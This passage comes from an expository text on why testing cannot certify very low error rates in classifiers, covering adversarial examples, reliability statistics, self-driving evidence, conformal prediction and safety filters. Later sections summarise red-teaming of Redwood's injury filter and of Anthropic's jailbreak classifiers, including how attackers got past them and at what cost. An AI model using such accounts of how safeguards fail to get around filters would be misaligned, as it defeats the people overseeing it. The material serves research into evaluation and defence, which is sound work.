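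Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues drew a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary, and calculated its volume as e^(−λn). For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. With λ at 2.91, the formula of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees an adversarial example only if the mean squared change per value is above about 0.93. Turning a completely black image white is a change of 1, and real attacks needed changes of between a millionth and a ten-thousandth.

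The exact λ values are somewhat doubtful. The calculation needs more images than dimensions, so the paper uses at least 30,000 images per class, made by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering only 300 original photographs of each kind of seed. A box around these altered copies is surely smaller than one around every possible photograph of that seed. But neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar colours, so a real class probably couldn't fill much of the cube.

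Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that larger images were not safer, even if the theorems no longer apply. They trained 192 networks on three sets of images at four resolutions, with four network designs and several defences, and attacked every network. Between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels, the mean squared change that fooled the most robust network at each resolution on 90% of the images fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20.

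These figures are averages per value, and the larger images have 39 times as many values. For the food photographs, the total length of the change rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. This increase fell well short of what the extra pixels allowed, because the images became 6.25 times longer and the reasoning about enlarged digits implies that the attack should have had to grow by the same factor.

This evidence counts against the first premise for photographs, at least in the strong form that the theorems need. Nobody has proved that nearby errors are inevitable in photographs, and human vision suggests that they aren't. Trained networks have them anyway, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the main cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

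### Why random noise rarely finds these errors

An engineer might try to detect nearby errors by adding random noise to the test images and watching for wrong labels. Sutton and colleagues prove that this is hopelessly inefficient in the simplest case. Suppose an image lies at distance ε from a flat boundary, and we pick random points within a larger distance δ of the image. The chance that a point lands across the boundary is at most

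½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

With 150,528 dimensions, the probability that random noise crosses the boundary is less than 10^-9,400 if the noise is up to twice as long as the successful attack, and about 10^-328 if it is up to ten times as long. Almost every random direction runs nearly parallel to the boundary, but an attacker can calculate the one that leads straight to it.

This agrees with the earlier result that a 1% error rate under noise implies nearby errors. In that case the noise was 388σ long, more than 160 times the 2.33σ distance to the boundary. In high dimensions, noise reaches a flat boundary only if it is far longer than the shortest attack.

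In the road-sign experiment, Sutton and colleagues tried 2,000 random changes on each image they could attack successfully. Random changes up to twice as long as the attack caused errors in 0.36% of these images. The figure rose to 5.1% for changes up to five times as long and 36% for changes up to ten times as long. With a ResNet50 on ImageNet, attacks worked on 94% of the images, but random changes up to ten times as long caused errors in only 2.5% of the successfully attacked images.

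These percentages are small, but much larger than the formula predicts. For road signs of 30 by 30 pixels and noise up to ten times the attack's length, 2,000 tries should succeed on at most about 0.1% of images, but they succeeded on 36%. Either the boundaries curve around the images, or the attack often missed the nearest error, so ε was smaller than it seemed. The theorem explains why noise is a poor way to detect errors, but it shouldn't be used to calculate how often noise will find them.

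Training on noisy images does not reliably make models resistant to attack either. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved resistance, but in Sutton and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments it made no significant difference to resistance and greatly reduced accuracy.

### Networks that are right on all the data and still unstable

Random noise fails to detect nearby errors because a gap separates the typical image from the decision boundary. Sutton and colleagues show that if this gap shrinks to nothing as the dimension grows, the probability that a random change crosses the boundary stays well above zero. Several of the same researchers study an extreme case in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023).

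A network can classify every training and validation example correctly, yet change its answer after an arbitrarily small change to nearly half of them. This has been proved for distributions in which the two classes are always at least a fixed distance apart, so the task itself is not ambiguous. With 10,000 examples, the probability that at least 4,800 are unstable in this way is more than 99.9%. The network's decision boundary is the surface of a cube, and the unstable examples sit exactly on its corners. In n dimensions, only a fraction 1/2^n of directions lead from a corner into the cube. In this construction, almost any random nudge therefore flips the label, and a test with random noise would expose the problem immediately.

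A second network with the same architecture also gets every example right and is stable around all of them. Its parameters can be arbitrarily close to those of the unstable network. A training method that uses only the number of errors on the examples can't distinguish the two, and Bastounis and colleagues show that keeping the parameters small doesn't help.

The theorem shows that zero errors on the training and validation data, even with well-separated classes, can't by itself establish that a classifier is stable. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces the unstable network. The distributions are artificial, and it would be very unlikely for half of a set of road-sign photographs to lie exactly on a network's boundary.

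For other distributions in the same family, the stable network can be provably stable around every training and validation example and still have a non-zero probability of being unstable on the next example. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that making this risk small would require certifying a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension.

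## What failure-free testing can show

A test can prove that a classifier makes no errors if it covers every possible input and we know the correct label for each one. A classifier that takes two whole numbers from 0 to 255 has only 65,536 possible inputs, and a laptop can try them all in moments. With five such numbers there are about 10^12 inputs, and a computer that checks a million a second needs 13 days. With eight numbers, the same computer needs about 580,000 years.

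### The zero-error horizon

A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could list, but a tester can check every case of one narrow task up to a certain size. The zero-error horizon, a measure that dates from January 2026, is the largest size up to which a model answers every question correctly. In the parity task, for example, the model must decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. The tester tries every string of length one, then length two, and so on until the model gets one wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, failed on the string 11000, so its horizon for parity is at most 4. It also failed to tell whether a string of about ten parentheses was balanced.

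A more accurate model can have a shorter horizon. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters made fewer multiplication errors than the 1.5-billion-parameter version (2,032 against 2,360), but its first error came at smaller numbers. The smallest Qwen2.5 model has a horizon of zero because it got the first product wrong.

Newer models can go further on some tasks. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a representative frontier model counted the items in a list correctly at all but a few isolated lengths up to 317, and broke down soon afterwards. Its zero-error horizon would end just before the first mistake, which could be far below 317. The paper also compared 77 models with step-by-step reasoning on and off. The median change in the counting limit was zero, even though reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read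 and write).

Even a complete check covers only one model, with one prompt and one way of running it. Many chatbots generate words partly at random, so a right answer doesn't guarantee the same answer next time. A faster method of running the Qwen2.5 models can also change the results on fewer than 1% of the questions, because it does the same arithmetic in a different order. Checking every input also soon becomes unmanageable, since there are about two billion strings of zeros and ones up to length 30.

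### The rule of three

For road signs a complete check is out of the question, so we have to work out what a clean test on a sample shows. Suppose a classifier has error probability p, and we test it on n images drawn independently from the input distribution. It gets all n right with probability (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. Now we ask how large p could be before a clean test would be a surprise. If we set the limit at a 5% chance, then

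e^(−pn) = 0.05, which gives p = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If the error probability p were above 3/n, the test would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no errors. Statisticians express this as 95% confidence that p is at most 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the numbers for industrial safety software. Claiming a failure probability below one in a thousand requires 3,000 failure-free runs for 95% confidence or 4,600 for 99%.

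A run without errors on 12,569 images, the size of the 2012 German traffic sign test, would put an upper limit of about one in 4,200 on the error probability. At 30 images a second, a camera takes 4,200 images in less than two and a half minutes. The limit holds only for photographs like those in the test.

The limit can also be far too pessimistic. The two-spheres network had an estimated error probability of 10^-20, but its error-free test on 20 million points gives a limit of only about one in seven million. The test alone could not rule out an error rate of one in ten million.

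The calculation still works if there are errors. The 95% limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n with one error in n tests, and to 6.3/n with two. But the calculation is invalid if developers fix the classifier and then count the earlier tests as tests of the new version.

### What counts as a test

Thirty consecutive photographs of the same stop sign are much closer to one test than to thirty, so for a car, n is closer to the number of separate signs it has passed than to the number of images it has recorded.

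Ladkin and Littlewood also require perfect failure detection, which is difficult. A monitor in a self-driving car may brake because the planned path looks dangerous. If nothing bad happens, Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, the safe outcome doesn't show whether the braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on the model they use. Salako and Muhammad also examine logs that record when a monitor failed but not how, so a false alarm looks the same as a missed danger. They show that an assessor who tries to be careful with such a log can still be dangerously optimistic.

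Failure-free testing can verify a modest reliability target. The protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, acts only when something goes wrong, so engineers can measure its reliability as the probability of failure per demand. Littlewood (2000) reports in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that 99% confidence in a failure probability of 10^-4 or lower requires about 46,000 failure-free demands, and that engineers ran a test of this size on the Sizewell software.

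### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

Aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is less than 10^-9 per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes 3 billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 342,000 years.

Two papers made this problem famous in 1993. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long a tester would have to wait for one failure. A system that fails with probability 10^-9 on a ten-hour mission runs for an average of 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years, but they thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

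They then looked at two ways around this. One is to run the tests faster than real time, which helps a lot if the system rarely receives input. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes only 16 days. But a flight controller receives about ten inputs a second, so to meet the same target, its failure probability can be at most 2.8 × 10^-15 per input.

The rule of three requires about 10^15 failure-free inputs at that failure probability. Faster computers have made the computing time manageable, since a data centre that classified 100 million images a second would finish in about four months. But nobody has 10^15 representative road photographs with correct labels, so a simulator would have to produce the images. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argued that for software in general, cheap computing allows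 much longer tests, but the main doubt is then whether the test equipment is trustworthy, including whatever decides if each answer was right. A simulator can label its images correctly because it generates the signs, but its snow may not look like real snow.

The other approach uses the errors found during development. Engineers test a program, fix the fault behind each failure and test again, then use a reliability growth model to extrapolate the trend in the failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six stages of bug removal. Assuming that the trend would continue perfectly, they found that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target and that the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

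*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why such trends flatten out. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing. After 74,364 seconds, nearly twelve times as long, it had risen to only 1,054 seconds. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only once in about 5,000 years of running.

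A fix can also introduce a fault worse than the old one. As a precaution, Littlewood therefore recommends treating a fixed program as new and counting only the failure-free operation since the last fix. This seems even more appropriate for neural networks, because retraining can change every parameter at once, including those that produced correct answers before.

### An even chance of as long again

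Littlewood and Strigini prefer to ask directly how long the software will keep working. Suppose it fails at a constant but unknown rate λ, has run for t₀ hours without failing, and we start out treating every possible value of λ as equally likely. Updating on the clean record gives λ the probability density t₀e^(−λt₀). For any particular λ, the chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the possible values of λ gives

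probability of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the result is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. We would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing before it had an even chance of running for another billion.

The only other source of confidence is what we believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, but is tested for only a thousand. The test adds so little evidence that the assessor essentially has to believe beforehand that the system meets the requirement.

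A developer's good record gives only limited support for such a belief. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and we started with no opinion about it, the chance that the next one also succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance of failure. The formula also holds only if the new system is just like the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

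Other writers often cite the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as a failure probability of 10^-4 per demand. Littlewood and Strigini reject this reading in their 2011 piece because the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

### Miles without a fatality

The rule of three suits driving because we know how often human drivers fail. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock published the best-known version of the calculation in a 2016 RAND Corporation study, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) revisits it with the same figures. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe, its makers need 3/(1.09 × 10^-8), or about 275 million, miles without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day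 and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance.

By 2020 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. Even if one unchanged version of the software had driven all 20 million without a fatality, we could conclude only that its fatality rate was at most about 14 times the human rate. Waymo had also driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation. If a simulated mile were as good evidence as a real one, driving that distance without a fatality would show a rate at most 1/36 of the human rate. The upper bound on the fatality rate could therefore vary by a factor of 500, depending on how far we trust the simulator.

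Showing that a fleet has few minor crashes takes much less driving than showing that it has few fatal ones. An event 100 times as common as a fatality needs only a hundredth of the distance, about 2.75 million miles. Minor crashes are useful evidence, but using them to predict deaths requires assuming that the two occur in the same proportion as they do for human drivers. That assumption could be wrong, because a system that almost never has minor crashes could still have a rare flaw that causes fatal ones.

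### Adding what we knew before the test

The figure of 275 million miles applies when we know nothing about the car except that it has driven without a fatality. Its makers know more, because they have run simulations and may have checked a simple backup system that can stop the car. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge, but it normally requires a prior distribution that assigns a probability to every possible fatality rate. With few or no failures in the data, the conclusion depends heavily on those probabilities, and nobody has good grounds for choosing all of them.

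Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the prior beliefs they can defend. It then finds the prior distribution that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable conclusion. In Zhao and colleagues' main example, the assessor has confidence θ that the car has met an engineering goal ε of 1.09 × 10^-10 fatalities per mile, one hundredth of the human rate, p. The assessor wants to establish that the car's true rate is at most p.

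When the test is free of fatalities, we can work out the worst case by hand:

1. The confidence θ belongs to rates at or below ε. A clean test favours lower rates, so the least favourable place for all of this probability is ε itself.
2. The remaining 1 − θ could lie anywhere above ε. It does the most damage just above p, because the claim is false there but a clean test is as likely as it can be when the claim is false.

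After n miles without a fatality, the odds that the claim is true are therefore at least

θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

For 95% confidence, these odds must reach 19 to 1. An assessor who starts with θ = 90% has odds of 9 to 1, so the test must improve them by a factor of about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. One who starts with θ = 10% needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

| Confidence beforehand that the goal is met | Fatality-free miles needed |
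|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| about 49% | 275 million, as in the RAND study |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The second and last rows follow from the same formula, and the last one shows the weakness of the approach. Someone who is 95% sure in advance that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver doesn't need to test it on the road at all. At 90%, the conclusion still depends mostly on the assessor's prior belief, so the question becomes whether anyone can justify being that sure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple, separately verified backup system could justify that confidence. That's reasonable if the backup is simple, but a backup that has to recognise a pedestrian before it can react has the same verification problem as the system it protects.

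The method does prevent the worse mistake of using a convenient prior distribution that adds confidence unnoticed. But it never supports a claim better than the engineering goal, however long the test.

One fatality greatly changes the results. For a target of 4.12 × 10^-9 fatalities per mile, Zhao and colleagues find that the 90% assessor needs 3.9 billion miles if one fatality occurs, while an assessor whose prior treats all rates as equally likely needs only 1.15 billion. The gap comes from a third assumption in their example, that no car can have a rate below 10^-15. After a fatality, the worst case puts the assessor's whole 90% at that limit, because a car that safe would almost never have killed anyone. A less extreme limit would reduce the distance considerably, so the result depends on a number that the assessor may not have chosen carefully.

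### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Some methods are designed to estimate error probabilities far below 3/n without observing any errors. They depend on assumptions about the inputs that the test missed, so the estimates are only as reliable as those assumptions.

RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) estimates how often random changes to one image will make a network mislabel it. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want regulators to use it to certify AI systems. RoMA needs only the score that the network gives each label, not access to the network's internals. It makes many random changes to the image within the perturbation radius and records the highest score that any wrong label receives each time. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, it applies a transformation that often makes them fit. Finally, it uses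 the fitted curve to estimate how often the score would cross the threshold for a failure.

Suppose that across 1,000 altered versions of a stop sign, the highest score for any wrong label averages 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A wrong label is certain to win if it scores above 0.5, which is six standard deviations above the average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the probability of this is about one in a billion. The rule of three, applied to the same 1,000 error-free results, gives three in a thousand. The difference, a factor of three million, comes entirely from the assumption of normality.

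A sample of 1,000 can test that assumption only within about three standard deviations of the average, where its scores fall. If one random change in 100,000 blots out the crucial part of the sign and produces a wrong score of 0.9, the sample has a 99% chance of containing no such case. The scores will then look normally distributed, and RoMA's estimate will be too low by a factor of 10,000.

Levy and Perl cite two checks of RoMA against exact answers. On small 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of an exact count and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours. With random typing errors in the input to a language model, the scores often failed the test for normality, yet RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94% when the true figures were 94.61% and 93.84%. These results are encouraging for failures that happen a few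 times in a hundred, but they are no evidence about failures that happen once in a billion, because an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times 10^-9.

An extension called gRoMA covers a whole category of images by averaging the results for many of them and adding a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true one. Levy and Perl propose using this to certify an emergency braking system to 10^-9, and say the developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance. For a margin of 10^-9 at 99% confidence, the inequality requires ln(100)/(2 × 10^-18), or about 2 × 10^18 images. At a million images a second, that would take more than 70,000 years, and RoMA would have to test many changed versions of each image.

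Importance sampling draws test inputs from a distribution that produces errors more often, then weights each input to correct for the change in its probability. For example, a sensor with normally distributed noise that fails when the noise exceeds six standard deviations will fail about once in a billion readings. If we draw the noise from a normal distribution centred on six standard deviations instead of zero, half of the draws are failures. With the correct weights, 10,000 draws estimate the true failure probability to within about 3%. Ordinary sampling would need more than a trillion draws to be as accurate.

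This doesn't require the failures to follow any particular curve, but the tester must know where to look for them. If the sensor also fails when the noise is below minus six, the shifted draws will almost never land there. The estimate will then be half the true value, and the data will contain no sign of the mistake. Salako and Muhammad note that engineers already use importance sampling to find rare, dangerous traffic scenarios faster. Such methods typically need a validated simulation or a fully specified statistical model, so some of the uncertainty shifts to whether that simulation or model is accurate.

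Hydrologists use extreme-value statistics to predict floods higher than any on record. A tester could apply the same method to near misses by scoring each input by how close it came to an error, measuring how the highest score grows with sample size, and extending the trend to the billions of inputs the system will receive in use. If the scores are normally distributed, for example, the highest is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average in a sample of 1,000, 3.9 in 10,000 and 4.4 in 100,000. The scores don't have to be normal, but the pattern among the highest scores has to continue beyond those observed. Extreme floods come after many smaller ones, but a sticker that turns a 3 into an 8 can produce a confident wrong label without any earlier near misses.

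### When the operating domain shifts

All of these calculations apply to the conditions of the test. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as past ones. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The maintainers' records of normal operation don't include that mode. A new customer's inputs could be almost identical but occasionally include that combination, and the software would fail every time.

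Developers may not know what their software depends on. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developers were sure it did not use GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

For a classifier, we can say a little more precisely how much of the old evidence still applies. Suppose that no image is more than r times as likely in the new conditions as in the old ones, except for a share s of new images that could not have occurred before. If the correct labels stay the same, the error probability is at most r times the old limit, plus s. For example, suppose a classifier has labelled 3 million independent test images without error, which limits its error probability to one in a million. Distant signs made up 10% of the test images but make up half of those on the motorway. If the signs look the same as before, r is 5 and the new limit is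 five in a million. If snow also produces images that could not have occurred in the test, and these make up 1% of the new images, the limit rises to just over 1%. A longer test on dry roads wouldn't lower it below 1%.

In practice nobody knows r or s exactly, so an assessor has to judge how similar the two places are. Zhao and colleagues apply conservative Bayesian inference to a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality, just enough for the 90% assessor to accept that it is as safe as a human driver. The company wants to use the car in a second city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs about 19 million more fatality-free miles there. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than twice what was enough in the first city, because the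 assessor's belief in the engineering goal applied only to the first city.

Driving more miles in the first city helps only up to a point. A very long clean record there shows that the car is extremely safe in that city, but it can't rule out that the car is less safe in the second. At 80% confidence, enough extra miles in the first city increase the number needed in the second.

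## Ruling out one kind of error by refusing more inputs

A filter that rejects everything never lets a dangerous item through, even under attack, and it needs no training, testing or proof. It is useless because it also rejects every safe item, but it shows that a filter can rule out one kind of error by making enough errors of the other kind. The practical question is how much a useful filter has to reject to rule out dangerous items.

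Suppose a filter blocks every item it labels harmful. Its false negative rate is the share of harmful items it misses, or lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of either rate. If 2% of items are harmful, a filter that blocks nothing is 98% accurate but misses every harmful item.

### Moving the threshold

Most filters give each item a score and block it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also blocks more harmless ones. The sensor used earlier to explain Bayes error, whose readings average −1 for one kind of item and +1 for the other, shows how steep the price can be. If the second kind is harmful, the threshold gives these results:

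| Share of harmful items missed | Harmless items blocked, one reading | Harmless items blocked, average of nine readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62.8% | 0.012% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86.2% | 0.18% |
| 1 in a million | 99.7% | 10.6% |
| none | 100% | 100% |

Taking more readings improves every trade-off between the two kinds of error, whereas moving the threshold only reduces one kind by increasing the other. The last row is the same in both columns because normally distributed noise can produce any reading, so a harmful item can look arbitrarily harmless.

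If no harmful item could score below some value, a threshold just under that value would catch every harmful item and still let some other items through. But a sample of harmful items gives only the lowest score seen so far, and the next harmful item may score lower.

### Answering "don't know"

A classifier that abstains gives no label when it is too uncertain. With one reading from the sensor, a classifier that always answers has an error rate of at least 15.9%. If it answers only when the reading is above 2 or below −2, the error rate among its answers falls to 0.84%, but it answers only 16% of the time.

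*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) rewards a language model during training for falling back instead of answering. In one experiment the reward for falling back was 0.4. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, the model does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above 40%. To raise that threshold to 99.9999%, the fallback would have to earn 0.999999, so a right answer would earn only 0.000001 more than falling back. The model would also need an accurate estimate of its chance of being right.

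### Conformal prediction

A road-sign classifier can also hedge by returning several labels. Conformal prediction is a method for doing this with a guarantee. The user chooses an error level α, and the method returns a set of labels C(x) for each new image x, such that

P(the correct label is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds for any classifier, though a poor one produces large sets. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a simple version, which works as follows for a classifier:

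1. Set aside n labelled images that played no part in training.
2. Give each one a score that is high when the classifier considers the correct label unlikely, such as 1 minus the probability it gives that label.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new image, return every label whose score is at most q.

With 999 images and α = 1%, q is the 990th score. If q is 0.95, the method returns every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 5%. A clear stop sign gets only the label "stop". The smudge gets three labels, because the classifier gives it a 70% probability of being a 50, 20% of being a 60 and 10% of being an 80.

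The proof requires only that the old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The score of the new image's correct label is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. So it has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, in which case the set contains the correct label.

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but data that arrive over time may not be, as when winter photographs follow summer ones. For such data, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) proves a weaker guarantee, which subtracts three error terms from the promised 1 − α. If those terms total 2 percentage points, a 99% guarantee falls to 97%.

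Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee is only an average over all images. If 1% of images show snow-covered signs, a method could leave out the correct label on every one of them and still include it on 99% of all images.

### Why α = 0 excludes nothing

If α is zero, step 3 requires the score in position n + 1, but there are only n scores. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) handles this by adding an infinite score to the end of the list. Then q is infinite, so every label qualifies and the set for each image contains all 43 road signs. The same happens for any α below 1/(n + 1). To guarantee an error rate of one in a billion and still exclude a label, the method needs about a billion calibration images.

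No method can avoid the problem at α = 0 without more information about the inputs. Suppose a method is claimed to make zero errors under every possible input distribution, but after seeing certain calibration images it leaves "80" out of the set for some new image. Some distribution can produce exactly those calibration images, followed by that new image with 80 as its correct label. Under that distribution the method has a chance of being wrong, so the claim is false. If a map is guaranteed to be correct and shows that a street has no limit above 50, the method can safely exclude 80 there.

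The same reasoning can guarantee a limit on how often a filter misses harmful items. Suppose the filter blocks everything that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring of n collected harmful items. If the next harmful item is exchangeable with those n, it has at most a 1/(n + 1) chance of getting through. The guarantee does not limit how many harmless items the filter blocks.

### Redwood's injury filter

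Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build a filter that would almost never miss and still be useful. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used injuries to fictional characters as a stand-in for catastrophes. An injury meant anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A second network, the classifier, scored how likely the new sentence was to describe someone being injured. If the score was too high, the filter discarded the sentence and the language model tried again, up to 100 times.

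The baseline classifier trained on 166,210 story excerpts, about 10% of them injurious. It then went through three rounds of adversarial training, where the attacks did not have to be small changes to existing excerpts.

1. Contractors wrote injurious excerpts by hand that the classifier scored below 5%. This round added 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, paraphrased the handwritten excerpts, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted. This added 12,514 examples, though human labellers judged only 21% of them injurious.
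3. Contractors rewrote excerpts with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This added 4,904 examples.

After each round, the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They removed an equal number of ordinary excerpts each time, so the amount of training data stayed the same.

The researchers then set the threshold at about 0.2%, the lowest they could go before people comparing filtered and unfiltered sentences found the stories noticeably worse. At that threshold, the filter discarded a sentence even if the classifier gave it only a small chance of being injurious. The test used 100,033 new excerpts, including 2,447 injurious ones.

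| Classifier | Injurious excerpts missed | Harmless excerpts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% |
| After handwritten attacks | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% |
| After paraphrases | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% |
| After tool-assisted attacks | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% |

Two misses in 2,447 is a rate of about 1 in 1,220. The 95% upper limit, using the calculation behind the rule of three, is 6.3/2,447, or about 1 in 390. Both figures assume that the labels are correct. Two labellers disagreed on 391 of the test excerpts, and although a third person settled each case, a handful of mistakes would be enough to change the result.

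Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The baseline did as well as the final classifier, so the low threshold explains the low miss rate. Ziegler and colleagues estimate that 0.0022% of the sentences passed by the final filter contain an injury, compared with about 2.4% of sentences without a filter. At the filtered rate, a service that published a million sentences a day would still publish about 22 that contain an injury.

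Such a low threshold was practical because a story can continue in many ways. If the filter discards a harmless sentence, the language model writes another. A car can't swap one road sign for another, so rejecting a quarter of all clear signs would be a much bigger problem.

Adversarial training did slow deliberate attacks. Contractors using the tool needed 13 minutes on average to find a miss in the baseline classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without it, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. Misses in the final classifier also tended to be less blatant. In one example that the baseline missed, a character says of another's missing hand, "It's your only one!" The worst of ten sampled misses in the final classifier only hinted that a character's father had died.

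Doubling the time an attacker needs is a modest gain if the aim is to avoid even one failure, because an attacker with half an hour could still expect to succeed. Random sampling would find a failure only about once in 45,000 sentences, so the test on ordinary stories was a poor guide to how the filter would perform against an attacker.

Redwood later judged that the project fell well short of its goal and that its first announcement was too positive. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one researcher got the final classifier to accept a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. Redwood suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks instead of getting better at recognising injuries. Redwood also blamed choices that a second attempt could change, such as using small models and training mostly on borderline injuries. The experiment is therefore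 weak evidence about what adversarial training could achieve if done better.

Ziegler and colleagues also asked for better ways to measure very low failure rates, since their test could barely distinguish two misses from three. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that a small part of the input space accounts for most of a language model's failures. Their method learns to draw test inputs from that part, and it revealed large differences between models with indistinguishable scores on standard benchmarks. Like other forms of importance sampling, it can miss failures in regions it rarely samples.

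### Filters against jailbreaks

The same trade-off affects the filters that protect chatbots from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trained to block help with weapons of mass destruction. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these filters reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but Claude refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests and needed 23.7% more computing power.

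Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced these drawbacks in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by filtering in two stages. A detector that needs very little computing monitors Claude's internal activations and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier. The system blocks an exchange only if the combined score from both is too high. A false positive in the first stage uses a little more computing but doesn't bother the user, so that stage can have a very low threshold. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged only 0.05% of queries.

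The evidence that it also misses less is weaker. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break it and found one serious vulnerability, an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on an older system. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The improvement could therefore be partly luck, even if we treat the attempts as independent, which they weren't. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that such tests regularly fail to find problems before a model's release.

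In February 2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, announced an automated attack that works against the best-defended systems. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had found weaknesses in every system it tested, though the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed 40-fold. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, measures this effort in money. For the two most secure of four leading models, none of its attacks produced a universal jailbreak for less than an estimated $14,000. Like Redwood's 26 minutes, these figures describe how hard failures are to find. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that no current technique can ensure the reliability that critical uses require.

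### A theorem about never being wrong

A system that always says "don't know" never makes a false claim, just as a filter that blocks everything never misses. We might hope to improve it until it answers every question that people can answer, without ever being wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that this is impossible for some tasks, given these definitions:

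- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain.
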